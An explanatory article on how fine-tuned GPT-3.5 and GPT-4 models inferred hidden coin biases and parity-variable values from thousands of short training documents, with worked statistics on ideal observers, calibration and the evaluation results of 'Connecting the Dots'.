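# How language models infer hidden probabilities and Boolean values from outcomes in their training data

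## What does it mean to infer a hidden value from scattered training examples?

A language model performs inductive out-of-context reasoning when it infers a hidden value from many separate training examples, none of which contains the value, and later uses it without any of those examples in its prompt. Researchers study this with small artificial tasks because they know both the hidden value and every piece of evidence the model received. One task uses a coin of unknown bias, and another uses a set of variables that are each secretly 0 or 1. Both come from *Connecting the Dots* (2024), by Treutlein, Choi, Betley and colleagues, who trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on thousands of very short documents.

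A document from the coin task can be as short as two lines of Python code:

```
from casino_backend.coins import KLS
print(KLS.flip())
```

The answer in this training document is a single letter, H for heads or T for tails. The package is fictional, and the coin's name, KLS, is meaningless. Other documents record flips of the same coin, some with the same result and some with the opposite one. After training, the model gets a different kind of question, which is whether 100 flips of KLS are more likely to have produced 70 heads or 80.

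Here is a document from the parity task, with its helper function rewritten as plain arithmetic:

```
from constants import UHYCS, WQQKG, RDLLW, ZAQMU
print((RDLLW + UHYCS + WQQKG + ZAQMU) % 2)
```

The answer is 1. The "% 2" takes the remainder after division by 2, so the program prints the parity of the four variables, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. The four values themselves never appear. Later the model has to give the value of one variable alone, say WQQKG. (It is 1, and the other three are 0.)

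### What the model trains on

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a symbol. To write, the model picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. After the coin document above, a model might assign 0.50 to H, 0.49 to T and the remaining 0.01 to all other tokens. We can use these probabilities to see what the model predicts about the coin without having it describe the coin in words.

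The probabilities depend on the model's weights, a very large collection of numbers that training adjusts. Developers usually first train a model to predict the next token in enormous amounts of internet text, then train it on pairs of prompts and responses so that it behaves like a chatbot (Schmitt-Ulms, 2025). Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a small, specific set of examples. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes a service in which a customer uploads a file of prompts, each with a correct response, and OpenAI uses the file to update the weights.

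Treutlein and colleagues trained only on the assistant's side of each document. If *x* is the prompt and *y* the answer, training adjusts the model to reduce the loss −log *p*(*y* | *x*), which is small when the model gives the actual answer a high probability. The loss doesn't measure how well the model predicts the code in the prompt, so in the first document above, the model is trained to predict only one letter. Each H slightly raises the probability of H after similar prompts and each T slightly lowers it, so the balance depends on how many there are of each.

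The coin documents come in 15 variants. In one, the program prints "success" or "fail" depending on whether a bet on heads won, and in another it prints "Yes" or "No" depending on whether the coin landed tails. A model that had learned only to produce the letter H would therefore not fit the training data, even for a coin that nearly always lands heads.

In *Deprecations*, OpenAI scheduled the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions used for the two tasks to shut down in September and October 2026, and no customer will be able to start a new fine-tuning job after January 6, 2027. If the shutdowns went as planned, nobody outside the company can repeat the experiments on the same models. Treutlein and colleagues also used Llama 3, a Meta model with downloadable weights, but only for the parity task.

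### The formal set-up

The hidden value is called the latent, and Treutlein and colleagues write it *z*. One function, φ_T, turns the latent into training documents, and another, φ_E, turns it into test questions:

*d*₁, *d*₂, …, *d*ₙ ∼ φ_T(*z*)  and  *Q* ∼ φ_E(*z*)

In the coin task, *z* is a list of four probabilities of heads, one for each of the coins KLS, MPQ, PKR and SQM. Two coins are fair, one favours heads and one favours tails. Each biased coin lands on its favoured side with probability 0.8 in half of the training runs and 0.7 in the other half. The function φ_T combines a coin, a variant of the code and an outcome, which is heads with that coin's probability. In the parity task, *z* is an assignment of values to eight variables, four of which are 1 and four 0. There φ_T picks four, five or six variable names and computes the parity of their values. The coin runs used 6,000 documents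 and the GPT parity runs used 32,000.

The test questions have to differ in form from the documents, and a model should be able to do well on them only if it has learned *z*. Answering them also requires skills from the model's earlier training. For example, the coin documents include no explanation of what a probability is or how to place a sensible bet. Some questions use the latent without asking for it, such as one that asks for a variable divided by 3. A reflection question asks for the latent directly, and Treutlein and colleagues never fine-tuned a model on such questions.

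Two further conditions make the reasoning "out-of-context". First, the prompt contains none of the training documents, unlike in in-context learning, where the examples are in the prompt and the weights don't change. Second, the model must answer immediately, without writing out intermediate steps. Whatever links the thousands of outcomes to the answer must therefore be in the weights, or in the computation the model performs with them when it processes the question.

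### Why one document is not enough

An observer who knows that KLS lands heads with probability either 0.7 or 0.8, and considers the two equally likely, learns little from one flip. A head raises the probability of the 0.8 hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.7), or about 0.53. A tail lowers it to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.3), or 0.4. Owain Evans, who came up with the idea for the experiments, estimated in the interview *Owain Evans on Situational Awareness and Out-Of-Context Reasoning* that one might need 50 or 100 flips to distinguish levels of bias. He doubted that a person who saw one flip a day for a hundred days could do it.

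A parity document is uninformative in another way, because it rules out combinations of values without making either value of a single variable more likely. Four variables have 16 possible settings, and the answer 1 eliminates eight of them. WQQKG is 1 in four of the remaining settings and 0 in the other four, so an observer who started with no opinion about WQQKG still has none. The observer can learn more by combining documents that share variables. Suppose another document gives 0 as the parity of UHYCS, WQQKG, RDLLW and a fifth variable, HKDHS. Adding the two sums cancels the three shared variables and shows that ZAQMU and HKDHS have different values.

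Most parity documents hide their bits completely, but a minority reveal one. The generating program draws names with replacement, so the same variable can occur twice in a sum, and two copies of a bit always cancel modulo 2. A reader who notices this can learn C from a single document of the form A + A + B + B + C. With eight names to draw from, about 18% of the five-name documents reduce to a single variable in this way, while documents with four or six names never do.

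The two tasks require different kinds of inference. A coin's bias has to be estimated from random outcomes. More flips narrow the range of plausible values but never reduce it to a single value, and an estimate can be slightly or badly wrong. Even with the exact bias, a model could not predict the next flip with certainty, so the best it can do on the training task is give heads the right probability. In the parity task, the hidden variables are bits that appear in the training data only in combination. The data contain no noise, so a modest number of well-chosen documents determines every bit, and a model that has inferred them all can predict each training answer with certainty. Any uncertainty in its answer about WQQKG is a shortcoming of the model, because the data fully determine that variable's value.

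### How to tell learning from a lucky habit

A correct answer is weak evidence that a model has learned anything. Suppose a model answers 1 nine times out of ten, whichever variable the question names. If the value of WQQKG is 1, the model will score 90% on it without having learned that value.

For this reason, Treutlein and colleagues compare many of their scores with a shuffled-prompt baseline. They keep the correct answer fixed, ask the model about other variables, and measure how often it still gives that answer. The habitual model still answers 1 in 90% of cases when asked about other variables, so its 90% score on WQQKG is no evidence that it has learned that variable's value. The table shows this comparison for three imaginary models, averaged over eight variables, four of which are 1.

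| Imaginary model | Score on the real questions | Shuffled-prompt baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers 1 in 90% of cases, whatever the variable | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Gives the right value in 80% of cases | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| Right in 50% of cases, wrong in 10%, unusable answer in 40% | 50% | 30% | 20 points |

The third row is there because fine-tuning on such narrow data damages the models somewhat. Treutlein and colleagues found that their parity models often gave invalid answers, such as an integer where the question required "True" or "False". A model like that can score no better than chance even if it has learned the variables. A score above the baseline shows only that the variable's name affects the answer, and the model may still be wrong half the time. For most of the multiple-choice questions about coins, the comparison is with chance, which is 50% for two options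 and 25% for four.

The model's score before fine-tuning would be a poor baseline. Without any training data on KLS, the model will often reasonably decline to answer, and refusals count as incorrect. Almost any fine-tuned model would score higher, even if fine-tuning had only made it less likely to refuse.

### Deleted facts and the hints that remain

The coin and parity tasks are two of a suite of five. In one of the other three, a model learns which city a label such as "City 50337" stands for from the distances and compass directions between it and known cities. In another, it learns a simple arithmetic function from examples that each give one input and its output. In the last, it learns that its examples come from a mixture of two functions, without seeing a name for either. After training, GPT-3.5 named the right city 56% of the time. In the parity task, it gave the right value of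 a variable an average probability of 80%. Its direct answers about the size of a coin's bias were only slightly better than the baseline.

Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, treats this kind of inference as one branch of out-of-context reasoning, in which a model reaches a conclusion that takes non-trivial reasoning, but the reasoning does not appear in the context window (the text the model has before it). The other main branch is deductive. For example, a model that immediately answers "Camilo José Cela" when asked who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born has presumably combined two facts without writing down the year. In an earlier talk, *Out of Context Reasoning in LLMs*, Evans (2023) described the conclusions as having "a logical or linguistic form", which fits an estimate of a coin's bias less well. The 2026 definition explicitly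 includes probabilistic and inductive reasoning. Evans notes that other definitions are in use.

Whether "reasoning" is the right word is debatable. In the interview with Evans, the host raised Steven Byrnes's objection that the model already has concepts of simple functions, and fine-tuning only attaches a new name to one of them. Evans accepted that this could be part of what happens. But fine-tuning still has to attach the name to the right concept, and this must draw on many documents, because one flip isn't enough to identify "heads 80% of the time".

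A worry about censoring training data motivated the experiments. A developer can remove every statement of a dangerous fact, such as how to make a pathogen, but indirect evidence may survive in other documents, such as descriptions of ordinary laboratory protocols, and a model might recover the fact by combining it. In the interview, Evans compared the simplest kind of filtering to redacting classified papers, which blacks out words but leaves the surrounding text for a detective to work from. Evans also conceded that deleting whole documents might make the inference much harder, and did not think that models were close to managing it. Removing facts from a model after training is difficult for a related reason. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) criticises existing methods for deleting facts one at a time when a model can infer some facts from others.

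Filtering has since done well in a direct test by Rathi and Radford (2026), who tried to keep medical knowledge out of models trained from scratch. They report in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that most leading AI companies now filter their training data to some extent. One of their methods is close to Evans's redaction. It replaces each medical token with a placeholder and keeps the rest of the document. On medical text, their largest models trained this way did only as well as ordinary models trained with less than a seven-thousandth of the computing power. Models trained on filtered data also scored at about chance on two sets of medical exam questions. A second method leaves the medical words visible but never trains the model to predict them. Rathi and Radford note that a model might still learn something about such words from context, citing Treutlein and colleagues,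 among others.

This is good evidence that leftover hints do not restore a whole field of knowledge, at least in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. It is weaker evidence about a single fact that many surviving documents bear on. The coin and parity tasks imitate this second case, since each coin has 1,500 documents that all give evidence about one number.

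## How precise and calibrated could an answer about a coin be?

A model may give the wrong bias for KLS because the flips it saw were unrepresentative, which can easily happen when there are few of them. A fair test compares the model with an ideal observer, who applies the rules of probability perfectly to the same flips. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) used this standard for flips in the prompt, and it works just as well for flips in the training data.

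### Telling 0.7 from 0.8

Suppose again that KLS lands heads with probability 0.7 or 0.8, with even odds beforehand. The observer counts the heads, *H*, in *n* flips and compares the count with a cut-off τ. If *H* is below τ the answer is 0.7, and otherwise it is 0.8. Treutlein and colleagues average the error rate over the two possibilities:

error = ½ · P(*H* ≥ τ | bias 0.7) + ½ · P(*H* < τ | bias 0.8)

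For each *n*, they choose the cut-off that makes this error smallest, then find the smallest *n* that brings it below a target. They find that an error below 10% takes 122 flips and an error below 5% takes 200. No other way of using the same flips does better on average, so these figures also apply to a language model, even if nothing in its weights resembles a cut-off.

The normal approximation gives almost the same numbers and shows where they come from. The number of heads in *n* flips of a coin with bias *p* has a standard deviation of √(*np*(1 − *p*)). This is 0.458√*n* for a bias of 0.7 and 0.400√*n* for 0.8. The expected counts, 0.7*n* and 0.8*n*, lie 0.1*n* apart. Put the cut-off *z* standard deviations above the lower count and *z* standard deviations below the higher one. The two distances must then fill the gap:

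0.458*z*√*n* + 0.400*z*√*n* = 0.1*n*, so √*n* ≈ 8.58*z* and *n* ≈ 73.7*z*²

A normal variable is more than 1.282 standard deviations above its mean 10% of the time, and more than 1.645 above it 5% of the time. With these values of *z*, the formula gives about 121 and 199 flips.

At 122 flips, the best cut-off for telling a 0.7 coin from a 0.8 coin is 92 heads. A 0.7 coin reaches 92 about 11% of the time, and a 0.8 coin falls short of it about 9% of the time, so the average error rate is just under 10%.

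Lower accuracy takes far fewer flips. An observer who sees one flip and answers 0.8 after heads and 0.7 after tails is right 55% of the time. Five flips are enough for 60%. Owain Evans's guess of 50 or 100 flips would give an accuracy of about 80% or 88%. So picking the right bias slightly more often than chance does not show that a model combined a hundred documents.

### What 1,500 documents allow

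In the actual experiments, the models were trained on far more than 122 flips per coin. The calculations below apply textbook formulas to the row counts in *Connecting the Dots*, but the paper does not include these calculations.

The 1,500 documents for each coin include 100 for each variant of the code. Treutlein and colleagues fixed the proportions of outcomes instead of simulating random flips, so the models cannot have been trained on an unlucky sample. For a coin with a true bias of 0.8, one answer follows each prompt 80 times and the other 20 times, which gives 1,200 favoured outcomes and 300 others in total.

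An observer who does not know that the proportions are fixed will treat the documents as independent flips. The standard error of the observed frequency is then √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,500), or about 0.010.

A Bayesian observer who starts from a uniform prior, which treats every bias between 0 and 1 as equally likely, gets practically the same result. After *k* favoured outcomes in *n* flips, the observer's belief about the bias is a Beta(*k* + 1, *n* − *k* + 1) distribution. Its mean, (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2), is also the observer's probability that the next flip lands on the favoured side. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula as its reference for beliefs about coins. With 1,200 favoured outcomes in 1,500 flips, as expected for a true bias of 0.8, the distribution is Beta(1201, 301).

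| Ideal observer after 1,500 documents | True bias 0.7 | True bias 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured outcomes | 1,050 | 1,200 |
| Mean estimate | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Standard deviation | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| 95% interval | 0.68 to 0.72 | 0.78 to 0.82 |
| Evidence against the other value | 42 nats | 39 nats |

The two intervals do not come close to overlapping. (Fine-tuning went through the documents four times, but a repeated document is not a new flip and does not narrow the interval.)

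The last row of the table measures evidence as the natural logarithm of a likelihood ratio, in units called nats. A head is 0.8/0.7 times as likely under a bias of 0.8 as under 0.7, so it adds ln(0.8/0.7), or 0.134 nats, in favour of 0.8. A tail subtracts ln(0.3/0.2), or 0.405 nats. If the true bias is 0.8, the average flip contributes

0.8 × 0.134 − 0.2 × 0.405 ≈ 0.026 nats

Each flip provides very little evidence, so even 122 flips leave a 10% risk of error. But the evidence adds up to about 39 nats over 1,500 flips, which would move an observer from even odds to odds of more than 10¹⁶ to 1 in favour of 0.8.

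For a coin that lands heads 80% of the time, the average training loss of a model that gives heads probability *q* is −0.8 ln *q* − 0.2 ln(1 − *q*). This is lowest at *q* = 0.8, where it equals 0.500. The loss is 0.526 at *q* = 0.7 and 0.545 at *q* = 0.9. The difference between the losses at 0.7 and 0.8 equals the 0.026 of evidence per flip. Training should therefore push a model towards the true bias from both sides, though the penalty for missing by 0.1 is small. Treutlein and colleagues expected their models to settle at the true value, and were surprised when the models overshot it.

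When Treutlein and colleagues score a bias that the model writes out itself, they allow an error of at most 0.1. For the ideal observer, that would be almost ten standard errors. One possible explanation for such an error is that the model fails to notice that the 15 variants describe the same coin, and learns each from its own 100 documents. But the standard error would then be 0.04, so an error of 0.1 would still be two and a half standard errors, and every variant contains the right proportion anyway.

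Or a model might strongly expect coins to be fair from the start, since most coins in its earlier training data presumably were. To pull the estimate from 0.8 down to 0.7, that expectation would have to carry as much weight as 750 flips, half heads and half tails. Such a strong expectation seems implausible for a coin called KLS from a package called casino_backend. An expectation of fairness would also pull the estimate towards 0.5, so it can't explain an overshoot.

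Lack of data therefore cannot explain an error of 0.1. A language model is not an ideal observer, and fine-tuning may not extract all the information in the documents. An error that large arises either when training changes the weights or when the model turns what it has learned into an answer.

### What "calibrated" can mean

Calibration is agreement between probabilities and frequencies, and a fine-tuned model can be checked for it in three ways. The learned bias, the probability the model gives a coin's favoured side when it predicts a flip, should match the true bias. The stated bias, the number the model gives when asked, should match it too. The model's confidence in the stated number should fit the amount of evidence behind it. A model can do well on one of these checks and badly on another.

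Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, study the kind of calibration that concerns the learned bias. They fine-tuned 12 models to produce random numbers from distributions named in the prompt. One of their two methods resembles the coin training, because each example contains one sampled outcome and training uses the ordinary loss. Both methods made the models' samples match the requested distributions much more closely, typically cutting the error by a half to three quarters. This held for kinds of distribution that the models had not trained on. Single outcomes can evidently teach a model to spread its probabilities sensibly, although here the prompt gave the parameters, so the models had no latent to infer.

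A model can state a bias accurately even when its predictions are inaccurate, so researchers have to measure the two separately. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to choose A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. It chose A in all 200 attempts. When they asked it to describe the distribution in a single answer, it gave 0.70 and 0.30. If we treat A as heads, GPT-4o's stated bias was exactly right, but its learned bias was far too high. The numbers were in the prompt, so GPT-4o only had to repeat them, and the result doesn't show whether a model can find a hidden bias.

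Stated numbers are also coarser than token probabilities. Models often round their stated confidences to multiples of 5%, according to *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), while fewer than 1% of token probabilities fall on such values. Rounding to the nearest 5% can move a stated bias by up to 0.025, more than twice the ideal observer's standard error. This rounding does no harm in the coin task, because 0.7 and 0.8 are multiples of 5%.

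It is harder to tell whether the model's confidence is warranted, because a single estimate doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. Under the uniform prior, seven heads in eight flips give an estimate of 0.80, the same as 1,200 in 1,500. If 16 more flips then give only four heads, the first estimate falls to 0.46 and the second to 0.79.

Li and colleagues use this kind of test to measure how many new flips a model's current estimate is worth. They gave nine models 64 flips in the prompt, either as a sequence of outcomes or as a count of heads and tails. Either form would be worth 64 flips to an ideal observer. For the models, the sequence was worth 20 to 53 flips and the count 9 to 151. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. Three of the models did much better when they could reason first. They wrote down the counts, and both forms were then worth 58 to 67 flips.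 The coin task does not allow such notes, and Li and colleagues did not test beliefs acquired through fine-tuning, so how firmly a fine-tuned model holds its estimate is still unknown.

Measuring calibration over many coins at once can also mislead. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, point out that a calibrated model may predict heads with probability 0.5 because it has learned that a coin is fair, or because it cannot distinguish two coins with opposite biases. The same ambiguity arises in the coin task, where the four probabilities of heads (0.5, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2) average 0.5. A model that ignored the names and always predicted 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated over the whole training set without having learned anything about any individual coin.

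Johnson and colleagues propose to expose such ignorance by letting a model see one outcome before it predicts another from the same source. A model that knows the coin is fair has no use for the hint and stays at 0.5. If it does not know which of the four coins it faces, a first head should raise its prediction for the second flip to 0.59, because a head is more likely to have come from the coin that favours heads. From this shift they calculate the variance of the true probability among the cases that the model lumps together:

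0.5 × (0.59 − 0.5) = 0.045

This corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.21. In *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026) study predictors that report such a variance along with their probability. Both groups call a predictor second-order calibrated if its probability and variance are both right. For the learned and stated biases, the simple remedy is to compare each with the truth one coin at a time. Requiring a prediction to be right for every combination of inputs is reasonable with four coins and 15 variants of the code, although Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, dismiss it as utopian in medicine.

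### Telling models apart without calibration

A model can also carry information about the true bias without being calibrated. Statisticians distinguish calibration from discrimination, which is the ability to give higher probabilities to cases where the event happens than to cases where it does not. Van Calster and colleagues describe two tools that predict a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. On data from two million British patients, the tools discriminated almost equally well, scoring 0.771 and 0.776 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the tool that scored 0.776 overestimated the risk. If treatment started at a predicted risk of 20%, 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 would have qualified for treatment using that tool, compared with 110 using the other.

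This score depends only on the order of the predictions. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues note in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) that dividing every predicted cancer risk by 100 would leave the score unchanged, even though no patient would then appear to need advanced surgery.

The same can happen with coins. Suppose every model trained on a bias of 0.8 gives the answer "0.8" a probability of 0.75, and every model trained on 0.7 gives the same answer 0.65. A cut-off at 0.70 would separate the two groups perfectly. But all the models give "0.8" the higher probability, so half are wrong, and the average probability of the correct answer is only 0.55. The biases they learned could also be wrong, say 0.95 and 0.85, and still separate the groups perfectly.

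Treutlein and colleagues could tell which bias a model had trained on from the probability it gave to "0.8". This worked for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models, although the models' own accuracy was low. The method requires a set of models to compare, because someone with just one fine-tuned model would not know where to put the cut-off.

Even so, the sorting is better evidence of aggregation than the models' own answers are. The limit on what *n* flips can reveal applies to any procedure that relies on them, including one in which an outside observer examines a model's probabilities. Sorting 22 of 24 models correctly is 92% accuracy, which would require about 140 flips. Twenty-four models are too few to estimate that rate precisely, and choosing a cut-off after seeing the probabilities would inflate it. But even a true rate of 75% would require information from more than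 30 flips.

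## What did the fine-tuned models say about the coins?

The fine-tuned models could often identify which side a coin was biased towards, GPT-4 more reliably than GPT-3.5, but neither was good at quantifying the bias. Treutlein and colleagues tested 24 versions of GPT-3.5 and eight of GPT-4 on six kinds of question.

### The training runs

Each model was trained on all four coins at once. The biased coins had a true bias of 0.7 for twelve GPT-3.5 models and four GPT-4 models, and 0.8 for another twelve and four. The coins changed roles from run to run, so KLS could favour heads in one model's data and be fair in another's. If KLS had always favoured heads, a quirk of the original model, such as a slight tendency to follow "KLS" with an H, could have been mistaken for learning.

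The 15 code variants and four coins make 60 different prompts, and each prompt occurs with both possible answers. No prompt has a single right answer for a model to memorise, so only the proportions of the two answers carry information about the coin.

Training updated each model's weights after every four documents, for a total of 6,000 updates over the four passes. The researchers chose the training settings in trial runs with GPT-3.5 and reused them for GPT-4. If the settings work better for one model, it is probably GPT-3.5.

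The two models did about equally well on the training task. The score is one minus the distance between the model's probabilities and the true ones, averaged over coins and variants. Even a model that gave heads a probability of 0.5 for every coin would still score 0.90 in the runs with a bias of 0.7 and 0.85 in the runs with 0.8, because it would be right about the fair coins and not far off on the others. It therefore helps that *Connecting the Dots* also shows separate scores for fair and unfair coins.

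In five of the six evaluations, the model picks from a list of options, and its score is the average probability it gives to the correct one. A model that always gives the correct option a probability of 0.55 scores 55%, even though its most probable answer is always correct. The researchers also swap the order of the options, so a model that always picks the first of two scores 50%. They present the results in a bar chart without printed values and describe them in words, so the results below are also given in words, except where the paper gives a count.

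### Which side does the coin favour?

Three of the evaluations require the model to know only the direction of a coin's bias. In the simplest, Treutlein and colleagues named a coin and had the model choose between two statements, that the coin is more likely to land heads or that it is less likely to. They asked about heads and tails for both biased coins. Random guessing would score 50%.

Another evaluation asks for a bet. The model hears that someone is about to flip KLS and that it must bet on heads, with a stake of either 25 or 75. If the coin lands heads it wins the stake, and otherwise it loses the stake. With a stake of *s* and a probability of heads *p*, the expected gain is

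*sp* − *s*(1 − *p*) = *s*(2*p* − 1)

| Probability of heads | Expected gain from staking 25 | Expected gain from staking 75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | +15 | +45 |
| 0.7 | +10 | +30 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −10 | −30 |
| 0.2 | −15 | −45 |

When the bet is on heads, staking 75 is correct if heads is more likely than tails. Otherwise, staking 25 is correct because it limits the expected loss. The prompt tells the model to maximise expected value over many bets, so it should not stake 25 on a favourable coin just to be cautious. The questions cover both biased coins and bets on either side, and each stake is correct in half of them. The baseline is therefore 50%, the score of a model that always stakes 75.

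To answer correctly in a single token, a model has to get from the coin's name to the side it favours, and then from that side to the stake. No training document mentions stakes of 25 or 75, although some of the code variants involve a bet on the outcome.

In the third evaluation, the model reads that someone wants to flip heads (or tails) and has to pick the best of four named coins. The question has 48 versions, one for each combination of coin order and desired side, and random guessing would be correct 25% of the time. Going from outcome to coin reverses the order in training, where the name always came before the outcome. Earlier studies that Treutlein and colleagues cite found that language models trained on a relationship in one order often can't use it in the other. The coin question is easier than those tests because the prompt includes all the candidate names and the model only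 has to compare them.

On these questions about direction, GPT-3.5 scored above the baseline and GPT-4 did very well. This shows that both models used the flips for something other than predicting more flips, but finding the favoured side doesn't take many flips. An ideal observer who knows that a coin favours one side with probability 0.7 can name that side with 90% accuracy after nine flips by picking the majority. For a probability of 0.8, five flips are enough. These numbers are far below the 122 flips needed to tell 0.7 from 0.8, so a good score on the bets doesn't show that a model has combined a hundred documents.

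### Is the coin biased at all?

The researchers also asked the models whether a coin was fair or biased. In one version of the question they used those two words, and in the other they asked whether heads and tails had equal or different probabilities. The wording made no meaningful difference, so they averaged the results from the two versions.

A model's score is the probability it gives to "biased" for biased coins, and its baseline is the probability it gives to "biased" for fair coins. A model that calls every coin biased scores 100%, but its baseline is also 100%, so the score doesn't show that it can tell biased coins from fair ones.

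GPT-3.5 failed this test, while GPT-4 did well. GPT-3.5 failed even though it had some success in saying which side a coin was more likely to land on, and a coin that favors one side is by definition biased. This may be because the model learned to associate KLS with heads and MPQ with tails. Each association directly gives the more likely side, but to say whether a coin is biased, the model has to give the same answer for KLS and MPQ, despite their opposite associations, and a different answer for a coin it doesn't strongly associate with either side. Treutlein and colleagues attribute part of GPT-4's advantage to better general reasoning, which fits this explanation but doesn't test it.

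According to the abstract of *Connecting the Dots*, models trained only on single coin flips can say whether a coin is biased. In the evaluation that directly tested this, GPT-4 could but GPT-3.5 could not.

### Writing the bias down as code

In the free-form evaluation, the model has to produce a number of its own. The prompt contains a piece of Python that defines a general coin, with an attribute called `heads` for the probability of landing heads. The model's job is to write the code for a particular coin, such as:

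```
class KLS(BaseCoin):
    heads = 0.8
```

The researchers drew 100 answers from each model and counted an answer as correct if it was within 0.1 of the true probability of heads. The heads-biased coin, the tails-biased coin and the pair of fair coins each contribute a third of the score. The baseline is a form of the shuffled-prompt baseline and compares each coin's answers with the true values of all the coins, including its own. A model that always answered 0.5 would be right only about the fair coins, and its score and baseline would both be one third.

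A tolerance of 0.1 is wide here because an answer of 0.75 counts as correct whether the true bias is 0.7 or 0.8. A model that had learned only the direction of each bias, and answered 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25 accordingly, would get a perfect score. The tolerance helps less if a model exaggerates the bias, since 0.85 is wrong for a coin with a bias of 0.7 and 0.95 is wrong for both.

Even with this tolerance, both models scored low, though above the baseline. Treutlein and colleagues had tried many other wordings, including a direct question about the probability of heads and a question about how many of 100 flips came up heads. They kept the coding exercise because it seemed to work slightly better. The low scores are therefore unlikely to be the result of a poor choice of wording, and if anything the chosen wording raised them slightly.

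GPT-4 did very well on the questions about which way a coin was biased and well on the one about fairness, but no better than GPT-3.5 when it had to write the probability as a number. A model that can tell heads coins, tails coins and fair coins apart has all the information it needs to write 0.75, 0.25 and 0.5. GPT-4 either failed to use that information in the code, or wrote numbers that were too extreme to be counted as correct.

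The table compares the scores two hypothetical models would get on all six evaluations. One ignores the coin's name and writes 0.5 when asked for a number. The other has learned which coins are fair and which side each biased coin favours, but not the size of the bias, and writes 0.75 or 0.25 for the biased coins.

| Evaluation | Ignores the coin's name | Has learned only the direction |
|---|---|---|
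| More or less likely | 50% | 100% |
| Bet of 25 or 75 | 50% | 100% |
| Choice of coin | 25% | 100% |
| Fair or biased | Equal to its baseline | 100%, with a baseline of 0% |
| Free-form code | 33% | 100% |
| 0.7 or 0.8 | 50% | 50% |

Only the last evaluation separates a model that has learned the size of the bias from one that hasn't.

### Is it 0.7 or 0.8?

The researchers asked the model whether 70 or 80 heads were more likely in 100 flips of KLS, and told it to ignore the other coins. They also asked directly whether the probability was 0.7 or 0.8, and got similar results.

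Taken literally, the question has a clear answer. If the bias is 0.8, exactly 80 heads is about 19 times as likely as exactly 70. If the bias is 0.7, exactly 70 is about 11 times as likely as exactly 80. The two counts are equally likely when the bias is just under 0.75, so a model that estimates any higher bias should answer 80.

All the models, including those trained on 0.7, gave the higher probability to the answer 0.8. Half of the models were therefore wrong, but those trained on 0.8 preferred that answer more strongly.

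The average score picks up this difference. Let *a* be the average probability that the models trained on 0.8 give to the answer 0.8, and let *b* be the same figure for the models trained on 0.7. The second group's probability of a correct answer is 1 − *b*, so the overall score is

½*a* + ½(1 − *b*) = ½ + ½(*a* − *b*)

A preference for 0.8 that all the models share cancels out, so only the gap between the groups raises the score above 50%. Since *b* was above one half, the score would have stayed below 75% even if the models trained on 0.8 had been perfect. Treutlein and colleagues describe the actual scores as low but above the baseline, with no difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

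The gap was still consistent enough for the researchers to sort 22 of the 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models correctly by the bias in their training data. *Connecting the Dots* does not state how they chose the cut-off between the two classes, or whether they fixed it before seeing the probabilities, so they may have picked the one that worked best.

Suppose we rank the eight GPT-4 models by the probability each gave to 0.8. Four were trained on 0.7 and four on 0.8, so there are 70 ways to arrange the two groups in the ranking. If training had no effect on the answers, all 70 would be equally likely, and only one puts the four models trained on 0.8 at the top. The chance of a perfect split in the right direction would therefore be 1 in 70, or about 1.4%, even with the most favourable cut-off.

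There are 2,704,156 ways to distribute the labels among the 24 GPT-3.5 models. In 276 of them, some cut-off classifies at least 22 models correctly, so the probability of this happening by chance is about 1 in 9,800. (The 276 is the number of ways to choose two things out of 24, and follows from the reflection principle for random walks.) If the cut-off were fixed in advance and each model had an even chance of being classified correctly, the probability would be about 1 in 56,000. Luck is not a plausible explanation in either case.

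GPT-4's perfect result does not show that it was better at this than GPT-3.5. If both had a true success rate of 22 in 24, a batch of eight models would get a perfect result about half the time.

The sorting shows that the models learned something about the size of the bias, as well as its direction, and that this affects a kind of answer they weren't trained to give. It doesn't show that the models contain anything like the number 0.8. Training might just associate KLS more strongly with heads when heads are more frequent, and a stronger association might make the model more likely to choose the larger of any two numbers. Its answers of 70 and 80 would then mean only "a lot" and "even more". A question with other options, such as 0.8 or 0.9, could help distinguish the two possibilities. If models trained on 0.8 chose 0.9, they would either be choosing the larger number or have learned too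 strong a bias.

Even the models trained on 0.7 favored 0.8. They may have had a general leaning towards the number 80, unrelated to the coins. But they had also learned a stronger bias than their data contained. If a model puts a 0.7 coin above 0.75, its estimate is closer to 0.8 than to 0.7, so 80 is the consistent answer. This kind of error could affect both models equally, which would explain why GPT-4's better reasoning didn't help here.

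### How much GPT-4 adds

Averaged over the six evaluations, GPT-4 scored higher than GPT-3.5. (One sentence in the paper's appendix states the opposite, but the main text and the detailed results contradict it.) GPT-4 did better on the questions about direction and fairness, but no better on the two about the size of the bias. The two models were equally good at predicting flips, so GPT-4's advantage seems to come from using what it had learned more effectively, rather than from learning more about the coins.

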